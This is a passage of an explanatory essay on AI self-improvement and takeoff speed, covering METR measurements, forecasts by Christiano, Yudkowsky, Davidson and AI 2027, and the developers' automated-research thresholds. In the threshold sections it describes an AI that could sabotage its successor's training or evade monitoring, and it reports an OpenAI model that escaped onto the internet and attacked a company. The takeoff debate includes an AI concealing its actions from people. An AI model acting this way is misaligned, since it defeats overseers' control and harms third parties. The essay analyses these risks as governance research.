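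Such long horizons are getting harder to measure. By early 2026 the best models could do nearly everything in METR's old set of tasks. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to prepare because someone has to do them first. Timing two experts on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work. For many of its longest tasks, METR had to estimate the human time instead.

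New tasks also make it hard to compare results over time. In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by March considered that forecast much too low. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to the original forecast, but it comes from harder tasks, so it doesn't show which view was right.

Much of research has no answer that a computer can check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it studied, but those three mostly test programming and mathematics, where developers can easily use automatic checks in training. Research also requires someone to choose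 what to work on, which tests with clear answers hardly measure. All this weakens the inference from METR's doubling at Anthropic to research as a whole.

Companies have begun to publish records of their models' pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training and doesn't require testing the model on tasks. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's record, and OpenAI published its own a month earlier. Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so it would miss any acceleration there.

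### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Outsiders seldom see how companies work on self-improving AI. TIME called an October 2026 report on their efforts "a rare look" (Perrigo, 2026, *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*). Most public information about OpenAI comes from the company itself.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers were writing more code and running more experiments, but the company expects a smaller increase in overall progress. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

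OpenAI's follow-up in November was more sober. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the company's agents finish 46% of the research tasks employees give them that would take a person two to four hours. An intern who failed more than half of such tasks would need a lot of supervision. The two announcements don't contradict each other, though, because an agent can fail half of these tasks and still succeed at some much longer ones.

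The figure is also far below METR's 27 hours, though both are for a success rate of about 50%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at a stricter 80% success rate. In that comparison, the time horizons that forecasters extrapolate from METR's data are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observes in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations predict.

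Naam is right that a 27-hour horizon does not mean AI can take over any 27-hour job. Real assignments are messier than METR's tasks, and employees may delegate the ones they find most awkward. But an unreliable agent can still save a lot of time. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and delegating it and checking the result takes 15 minutes. If the agent succeeds 46% of the time and the researcher does the rest by hand, the average time falls to under 1.9 hours, making the work 1.6 times faster. The saving depends on how easily the researcher can recognise a failure. If delegating and checking took an hour and a half, the average would be about 3.1 hours, slightly longer than doing the task by hand.

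Less is public about Google DeepMind, apart from individual results such as AlphaEvolve's improvements to chips. The task lengths that Naam uses come from the documentation for Google's Gemini 4 Argon model. They measure how long a task Google's AI can finish reliably, but not how much the AI speeds up the company's research.

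## Would the change be sudden or gradual, and how long might it take?

Long before anyone could measure how much AI helps with AI research, people used economic history, biology and analogies with physics to argue about how quickly AI would move from general intelligence to superintelligence. These arguments still matter because measurements of recent progress can't show whether the trend will continue, level off or jump.

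### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the speed of takeoff as a fraction:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further gain takes.

Bostrom thought the effort going into improving an AI could climb steeply around human level, because the AI itself would start to contribute. Suppose a team supplies 100 units of effort, and its AI supplies as many units as its ability score. As the score rises from 10 to 100, the total effort rises from 110 to 200, so the speed of progress less than doubles. As the score rises from 100 to 1,000, the total rises to 1,100, and progress becomes more than five times faster. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which the AI begins to supply most of the effort.

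The difficulty of improving the system, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance, could also fall. If a project lacks a single component, adding it might suddenly make everything else work. Bostrom also imagined a machine that learned to read well and then quickly took in most of what people have written. But language models absorbed much of the internet while still well below human level, so most of that gain has already happened.

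We can't predict a jump from Bostrom's fraction alone, because he had no measurements of recalcitrance. Forethought's growth equation puts the same idea in a form that researchers can fit to data. So far, some of their estimates imply that progress would accelerate and others that it would slow down.

### One project or a whole economy

In 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated in blog posts whether one AI project could leave the rest of the world behind. Yudkowsky thought it could, because an AI that understood its own design could improve it without outside help, and a few deep insights might put one team far ahead before its rivals caught up. Hanson expected AI to advance as most technology does, through many small improvements by firms that trade with and copy one another. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster, but no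 single farm or factory outgrew everyone else. They debated again in person in 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street, which planned a new panel on the question for October 2026, according to Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026).

The AI industry has so far developed more as Hanson expected, with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google having models of broadly similar strength. It is harder to tell whose view the technology supports. In a written exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky judged that events were supporting his side even more than he had expected, and that simple methods might be enough. The leading systems do rely on a few general learning methods, but they also need enormous amounts of data, which fits Hanson's view that an AI's stock of knowledge would matter more than its design.

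### Four years before one

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training chatbots on human feedback, predicted a slow takeoff, which he defined as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, whereas at 3% a year it takes about 23 years. Even this slow takeoff would therefore be far faster than any growth the world economy has had.

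His main argument is that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, which would already be extremely valuable. Suppose a company can raise the money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, it could have spent half as much on an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and made enormous profits in those six months. Competition should therefore fill any large gap in capability on the way to superintelligence.

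Yudkowsky replied to the essay line by line. He accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first, but denied that it would have nearly the same effect. A system with 19 of the 20 necessary insights might have much less than 95% of the ability. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, added little to earlier AI techniques but broke the trend in Go performance. And 95% of an ability does not always bring 95% of its effect. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would avoid anything suspicious, because people would notice the rest, while one that was certain it could hide everything might act at once.

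He also compared self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, in which a tiny difference in how many new neutrons each neutron produces makes a huge difference to the result. If this number is 0.999 in one reactor and 1.001 in another, and both start with a million neutrons, then after 10,000 generations the first has about 45 left and the second has about 22 billion.

A smooth process can have a threshold, but crossing it need not feel sudden. Neutrons in a nuclear chain reaction go through thousands of generations a second, while a round of AI research can take months. With a growth factor of 1.001 per round and a round every three months, the gain after a year would be only 0.4%. For AI to take off quickly, the factor would have to be well above 1 or the rounds very short.

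Yudkowsky also expected Christiano's prediction to fail for a reason that has little to do with AI's abilities. Countries could already raise output a great deal by opening their borders and building more houses, but their laws prevent it, and he expected laws to stop AI from building houses too. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day, but most of the delay comes afterwards. He therefore expected world output to stay close to its trend until an AI could act without permission. If he is right, output could stay near its trend while AI's abilities rose smoothly, so we can't use Christiano's test to tell whether those abilities will jump.

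### Apes and people

The best evidence for a jump is biological, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe it in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A human brain has much the same parts as a chimpanzee's, and the main anatomical difference is that it is three or four times larger. Our ancestors' brains grew gradually, but people can build spacecraft and chimpanzees can't get even a tenth of the way to building one. Human brains evolved for tasks like making hand axes and outwitting rivals, yet they can also do nuclear physics.

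Christiano replied that natural selection favoured survival and reproduction rather than technology, and that a trait can change abruptly when it is not being selected for. Chimpanzees are bad at technology largely because they were never selected for it. AI developers, however, try to make every system as useful as possible. If general ability is useful, they will accept a slow, expensive or weak form of it early on and then improve it, so usefulness should rise fairly steadily.

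Yudkowsky answered that this only explains why AI might differ from the human case, and is not evidence that AI's path will be smooth. He argued that natural selection changes few genes at a time, so whatever separates people from apes can't be very complicated. He concluded that the human case proves a fairly small change to a mind can open up a huge range of new fields, and that AI developers could come across a similar change.

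The two arguments are compatible. Christiano gives a good reason to expect general ability to appear early, and Yudkowsky shows that a jump is still possible afterwards.

The growth of language models is a rough test of whether size alone can produce a sudden jump in ability. The supplement puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 1.5 billion parameters and cites an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, released four years later. That 1,200-fold increase is equivalent to tripling or quadrupling in size five or six times. The models improved enormously, but no single step opened a gap like the one between apes and people. This is some evidence that size alone isn't enough to produce such a jump, although parameters and brain tissue aren't directly comparable and a threshold could still lie ahead.

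Yudkowsky and Soares accept that AI may not repeat the human jump. Language and science may have transformed human life, but AI models learned about both from the start. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI may be missing something else, such as long-term memory, continual learning or the ability to build better AI. They consider a fast takeoff fairly likely, but their central claim, that superintelligence would kill everyone, requires only that AI keep improving until it surpasses people. They see the possibility of a threshold mainly as a reason to act early. Our ancestors took millions of years to get halfway to the moon and two days to travel the rest, so anyone who waited for the halfway point would have had almost no warning.

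### Who has been right so far?

Christiano's economic prediction cannot be judged yet, because world output has not doubled within either one year or four. His account of how AI would develop has held up better than Yudkowsky's. General ability arrived early, in a weak form, in language models, and developers have improved it step by step. In 2021, Yudkowsky said nobody had yet seen a system between the shallow generality of GPT-3 and the deeper generality of people, but the best models of 2026 are in that range.

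AI has begun to help with AI research well before it can do that research alone. Christiano predicted that AI would be mediocre at self-improvement before it was great at it. Yudkowsky replied that the gap might be a month, or even an hour. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, mostly because of AI, suggests that the mediocre stage has already lasted longer than a month.

Yudkowsky has been more accurate about the economy. He expected prototypes to be far ahead of anything in wide commercial use, and old rules and habits to slow growth. Anthropic's Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November, but world output is growing by far less than 19% a year.

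Some past advances in AI look either sudden or gradual, depending on what one measures. AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol shocked the public, but researchers could afterwards plot steady improvement in the methods. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about language models, which suddenly became much more useful even though their underlying design was only moderately better than competing designs.

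Christiano now considers a very fast transition plausible. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he estimated a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes him as seeing "very little chance" that the transition will look smooth. If superintelligence arrived that soon and then doubled world output within a year, Christiano's 2018 prediction that a four-year doubling would come first would probably fail, because there would hardly be time for one.

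### From AGI to superintelligence

Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days; moderate if it lasts months or years; and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. He thought a slow takeoff unlikely. A six-month takeoff would be moderate by his standard, although most people now would call it fast.

In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson's best guess is that AI would take less than a year to go from matching professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks to far surpassing people at virtually all of them. He argues that AGI would increase the effort going into software research more than tenfold, at a time when software efficiency was already doubling about once a year.

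If ten times the labour made progress ten times faster, software efficiency would double ten times in a year, increasing about a thousandfold. But with Forethought's later central values, ten times the labour only doubles the pace. Davidson's estimate then requires either far more than ten times the labour, which many fast copies of an AGI could supply, or a short distance between AGI and superintelligence. In about 60% of Forethought's simulations, at least three years of AI progress happen in one year. The distance is still the weaker part of the argument, because nobody knows how many years of progress it represents.

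Most of Davidson's report is about an earlier interval, from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He guessed that crossing it would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, or four orders of magnitude. If effective compute grew by half an order of magnitude a year, that would take eight years. A more careful model of human investment lengthened this to about 12 years, and adding AI's own contribution cut it to five. When he allowed for uncertainty in all the inputs, his median was three years, with a one-in-five chance of less than ten months and a one-in-five chance of more than ten years.

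### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known scenario of a short takeoff is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). It describes four stages of AI progress: a superhuman coder, an AI researcher better than any person, one far better still, and finally superintelligence in every field. Each kind of AI speeds up the research that leads to the next, and the progression from fully automated coding to superintelligence all happens during 2027. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median forecasts were somewhat later.

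They have since revised their forecasts several times. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to roughly 75%. At 65% of the scenario's speed, a one-year takeoff would last about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029.

Their forecasts for the first step, an automated coder, moved in the other direction. They define an automated coder as AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened their forecasts slightly again.

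The largest revision came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. A company that had one would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. They call this top-expert-dominating AI because it would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks. If both forecasts are right, the step from the first kind of AI to the second could take less than a year.

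Lifland and colleagues used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Their existing model, keeping only runs that match the current speed-up from AI | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to investigate) | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
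| Extending staff estimates of how much faster AI makes their work | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if so much of the data didn't come from the same company. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up as large as METR's figures imply had a chance of under 4% in even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model. They have possible explanations for the model's failure but no firm conclusion. The error shows that the old forecast was too cautious, but a model that was so wrong so recently is a poor guide to the exact month.

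### Why the simple extrapolation may fail

A few days before that revision, Cotra had reached a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. If AI makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, they can do most of a year's work in a month. Their work produces better AI, which speeds them up further. If this keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year.

It may not keep compounding, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, and researchers might run out of chips for experiments.

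Even if the extrapolation holds for AI research, it may not hold for superintelligence. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, which is only the first step towards superintelligence. An AI that beats every human AI researcher may still need data from medicine, law or business before it can beat the experts in those fields, and progress may be slower on tasks without clear right answers. METR's report gives people who already expected such a bottleneck no reason to change their minds. Tadepalli also suspects that extra computing power for experiments caused some of Anthropic's acceleration, which would mean that AI itself contributed less.

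Kokotajlo expects these limits to disappear fairly quickly once AI research is fully automated. He argues in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that AI systems would soon need much less data to learn, and could then pick up new fields from experience. This is plausible, because the need for so much data is a problem that AI researchers can work on. But a system that learns quickly still needs access to the relevant experience, which takes time to collect in some fields.

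In that discussion, Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, gives a 10–20% chance that software alone will set off an explosion within three years, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Erdil doubts that a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data could support many orders of magnitude of improvement. His median date for full automation is 2040. Patel still found that the two agreed on more than he had expected, since even a 20% chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 would call for serious preparation.

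Recent forecasting records somewhat favour the shorter estimates. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated AI progress most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Only company leaders tended to overestimate it, and only slightly. But these forecasts were about the next few advances in AI, and success there may not carry over to predicting the transition from AGI to superintelligence, which no one has observed.

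### Different start and end points

The published estimates look more contradictory than they are, because few of them measure the same interval:

| Forecaster | Start | End | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Probably not decades |
| Open Philanthropy | AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI that could automate all of them | Median of 3 years |
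| Open Philanthropy | AI as good as professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI far better than people at virtually all of them | Less than a year |
| *AI 2027* | Fully automated coding | Superintelligence | About a year |
| Patel | AI as good as the best human AI researchers | AI as good as the best experts in every field | Soon afterwards, and by 2030 |
| Cotra | November 2026 | Superintelligence | Less than a year, if acceleration compounds |
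| Christiano | November 2026 | Superintelligence | One-in-three chance within a year, without a slowdown |
| Erdil | November 2026 | AI better than any human expert | About a 20% chance before 2029 |

The last three start from the present, so they combine the time until AGI with the time from AGI to superintelligence. Erdil's low probability, for instance, could mean that he expects a late arrival of AGI, a long takeoff, or both.

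Surveys seldom ask experts how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. Vincent Müller and Bostrom did ask, in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years, and a 75% chance within 30. The survey predates today's language models, so it is weak evidence of what experts think now.

Two people can also agree about every future event and still disagree about the length of takeoff. Suppose Anna and Ben both expect the following:

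| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 2027 | AI matches a typical person on most cognitive tasks |
| 2029 | AI can do all AI research |
| 2030 | AI beats the top experts in every field |
| 2032 | AI beats large, well-coordinated groups of experts |
| 2035 | Technology designed by AI has transformed industry |

Anna and Ben expect the same future but give different lengths for the takeoff from AGI to superintelligence because they define those terms differently. Anna uses "AGI" for AI that can do all AI research and "superintelligence" for AI that beats the top experts, and she expects the takeoff to last one year. Ben uses Google DeepMind's definitions of both terms and expects five years. His answer would be eight years if he counted the takeoff as complete only once industry had changed.

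People often mean different things when they discuss AI timelines. In her newsletter, *Planned Obsolescence*, Cotra writes that people who expect AGI within a year or two often have a milder version in mind, which makes the takeoff afterwards look longer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six events that people may have in mind, from AI taking over AI research to the death of everyone on Earth.

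In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) measures takeoff in physical technology, which avoids the words "AGI" and "superintelligence". She imagines that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics, and asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, these fields would then make in each calendar year. On the fast view, AI first improves itself for months, with little visible effect, and then produces centuries' worth of technology within months or less. On the slow view, the feedback loop also needs robots and factories, so the same transformation takes years. Many sceptics expect research to go only modestly faster, which would mean no takeoff.

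These are substantive disagreements with practical consequences. A country with a six-month lead in AI could impose its will on everyone else if that lead gave it weapons centuries more advanced, but not if it gave only a few extra months of progress in other fields.

Shared definitions would therefore remove only some of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Kokotajlo and Tadepalli differ most clearly on whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else. Anthropic's internal records can't settle that question. Better evidence would come from fields such as medicine and law, where researchers could check whether AI improves faster there as AI research speeds up.

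## Which thresholds mark the transition, and have any been crossed?

AI developers have to decide how careful to be before forecasters agree, so the leading companies name thresholds in advance and list the precautions they will take when AI reaches them. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its threshold for AI research done by AI. It based this judgment on the progress it expected, and its rules did not require it to stop or slow down.

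### Ability, speed and control

Some thresholds are levels of ability, such as AGI, superintelligence, and the superhuman coder and researcher in *AI 2027*. These thresholds help a developer decide who may use a system and how closely to guard it. Evaluators can test whether a system has reached one by giving it hard tasks, or by seeing whether a company still needs its human researchers.

Rate thresholds concern the speed of progress. Crossing one is a sign that people have less and less time to test each new system, even if AI can't yet do all the research. To tell whether one has been crossed, analysts need a measure of capability that stays comparable for years, and a way to separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips and staff. Another rate threshold is r = 1, above which fully automated research would accelerate, but researchers can estimate r only indirectly.

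The most serious thresholds are points past which people could no longer correct the system. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes one way a company could move towards such a point. If it relies heavily on an AI that has some capacity for deception and wide access to the company's systems, the AI could commit sabotage that irreversibly raises the chance of a later catastrophe. It might tamper with its successor's training, or with the evidence people use to judge whether the successor is safe.

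Sabotage that people can't reverse has generally gone unnoticed, so developers can't wait to observe this threshold directly. They have to look for earlier signs, such as whether an AI can evade monitoring in a deliberate test. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI in such settings from "very low" to "low", according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has risk tiers for loss of control.

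### The developers' rules

The version of Anthropic's policy in force since 8 July 2026 has two triggers for automated research, either of which is enough. The ability trigger is met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five.

For the rate trigger, "dramatic acceleration", to apply, Anthropic must observe or expect its AI's overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI. The pace must also be twice the fastest that Anthropic sustained, over at least three model generations, before AI contributed much. Automated research must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must be likely if the trend continues.

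Doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one. In the policy's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 9 × 9, or 81-fold. If computing power still tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, equivalent to three years of progress at the original rate. Making researchers twice as productive would therefore fall well short of the threshold.

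In July, Anthropic revised the threshold to address the case where AI only offsets a slowdown. If easy ideas are running out and progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, then AI that keeps the pace constant has doubled it relative to what it would have been. Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the two effects might keep balancing and progress might never accelerate. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It has revised the threshold four times since introducing it in October 2024.

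OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, which OpenAI (2026) described in May as still the foundation of its approach, defines two levels for AI self-improvement. AI reaches the High level when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level when it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or when it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is a step like the one from its o1 model to o3 taking only four weeks.

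Five times the pace of 2024 is a much higher threshold than Anthropic's doubling. The acceleration that METR found at Anthropic would be far too small to reach OpenAI's Critical level by this measure.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has separate levels for automation and acceleration. AI reaches the automation level when it can do all the work of any Google team devoted to improving AI, at about the same cost. It reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. The forecasting company FutureSearch reports that the documentation for Google's Gemini 4 Argon model lists both levels as not reached. FutureSearch puts the chance that Google will report reaching either level before the end of 2027 at about 31%.

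| Developer and trigger | Measure | Who decides | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: full replacement of its researchers | Models' ability and cost | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Planned work on security, logging and alignment tests; an externally reviewed risk report |
| Anthropic: dramatic acceleration | Twice the earlier pace, observed or expected | The same | The same |
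| OpenAI: High | Help equal to a mid-career engineer for each researcher | Company leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group | Safeguards before deployment |
| OpenAI: Critical | Superhuman research scientist, or a generation in a fifth of the 2024 time | The same | Safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
| Google DeepMind: automation | Ability to do any AI research team's work at similar cost | Google's internal governance bodies | Stronger security; a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |
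| Google DeepMind: acceleration | Progress substantially faster than in the past | The same | The same |

OpenAI's Critical level has the strictest consequence, but *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that the framework never defines which safeguards would be sufficient. The framework also leaves "superhuman research scientist" vague, although AI is already superhuman at some narrower research tasks.

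Anthropic also had a stricter rule until February 2026. It would have stopped training AI that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic now argues that if one careful company paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This worry is reasonable, but the new threshold constrains Anthropic much less than the old one did.

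### From "very low" risk to a threshold met

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* agreed, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a weak staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion partly because its own tests suggested that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, wasn't capable enough.

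By June, such tests were becoming less useful. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. In a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but METR didn't have enough hard tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities.

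Anthropic's August report rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before because the models had saturated its best task-based tests. The public version put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* quotes the private version as adding that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

METR read the private version and calculated that its figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. The danger is the same at 1.97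 as at 2, so the public would have learned more from "about two" than from "less than two".

Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. According to Zinner, the company warned on 26 October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened. It also told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. METR published its estimate of a twofold acceleration three days later, and the next day Cotra argued that, based on METR's findings, Anthropic had already crossed it.

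Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model also did not seem close to able to replace the company's researchers. The next day, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, because of "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

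Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The filing didn't specify which future models the company had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Since Anthropic had also redacted its forecasts from METR's assessment, outsiders can't check whether its expectation of passing the threshold is sound.

### What Anthropic then had to do

Under its policy for this threshold, Anthropic plans to carry out ambitious security research, keep central logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It will also examine its models' behaviour and inner workings for dangerous tendencies. Its internal testers should become better at getting round its safeguards than all the participants in its bug-bounty programmes combined. The company will report on all this, subject to review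 by at least one independent outside expert. Some of the work had started long before, with the planned security projects that Anthropic had launched by April.

The policy recommends much more for the industry as a whole. Developers should make a strong case that nobody, including their own chief executives and spies backed by a powerful state, could use their models to cause a catastrophe. They should also show that the models are unlikely to cause one on their own. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard unless others do.

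Anthropic promises to delay development, if necessary, in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a model past the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the catastrophic risk is contained, but Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker. Probably neither promise applies, because OpenAI and Google have models about as strong as Anthropic's, and neither has publicly made the case that it has contained the risk.

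The rules on outside review also have a gap. They require review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. But Anthropic declared the threshold met without identifying any such model. The company still plans to include outside review, so the gap may never matter, though a plan is less binding than a requirement. The next regular report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last. If the pace of progress really has doubled, those six months will bring as much progress as a year did before.

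### Where thresholds fail

Ability thresholds tend to be met late because AI's abilities are uneven. An AI could do 95% of a company's research far faster than its staff and still be unable to replace them all, if it were bad at choosing what to investigate. Anthropic's ability trigger would not be met in that case, even though research was moving much faster. A rate threshold can detect the speedup, which is a good reason to have both.

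But the rate is hard to measure. The 95% interval around METR's main estimate extends from well below Anthropic's threshold to well above it. More time would help, but progress continues in the meantime. Suppose an index of capability used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 20. After three months, the extra gain is only 2.5 points, which analysts could easily miss if each score might be off by three points. After a year, the extra gain is 10 points and much easier to see, but by then the company has made two years' progress at the old rate.

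OpenAI's Critical level has the same problem, but worse. If each generation took four weeks and OpenAI waited three months to confirm the trend, it would build three new generations while it waited. Anthropic avoids the delay by counting expected progress. This is sensible for a warning, but outsiders usually can't check a forecast the way they could check a measurement.

Forecasts of this kind can be useful. In April 2025, *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* projected from the existing trend that AI agents might complete week-long software tasks by early 2027. If the trend that Kinniment and colleagues measured in November 2026 continues, the longest time horizon will reach 40 hours, a working week, in late January 2027. Their tasks are harder than the earlier ones, so the comparison is rough, but a company that had prepared for the 2025 forecast would have been ready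 at about the right time.

Developers also judge themselves. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its risk assessment is adequate. Its board must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with other developers' risks. According to the critique of OpenAI's red line, self-improvement was the only risk category in the GPT-5.5 documentation that no outside body had evaluated. Outside groups had tested the model's biological and cyber abilities.

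A dispute over OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities shows how much discretion companies have when they judge their own models. In July 2026 an OpenAI model exploited an unknown flaw, escaped onto the internet and attacked another company. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this didn't meet the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. On another reading, Critical required a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. OpenAI later concluded from new results that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities. Acting on uncertainty is better than waiting for proof, but the company still decides how much uncertainty is enough to act on.

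Anthropic's declaration is some evidence that a company can rule against itself. But the admission was fairly easy to make, because the policy no longer demanded a halt and a company selling shares has legal reasons not to hide a risk. Honesty would be much harder if crossing a threshold meant stopping the company's most valuable project.

### Earlier warnings and outside checks

Developers can set a threshold well below the level they fear, so that crossing it leaves time to prepare. METR treats Anthropic's threshold as this kind of early warning, so it could consider the July models low-risk while thinking they might have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's policy also suggests adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder consequences.

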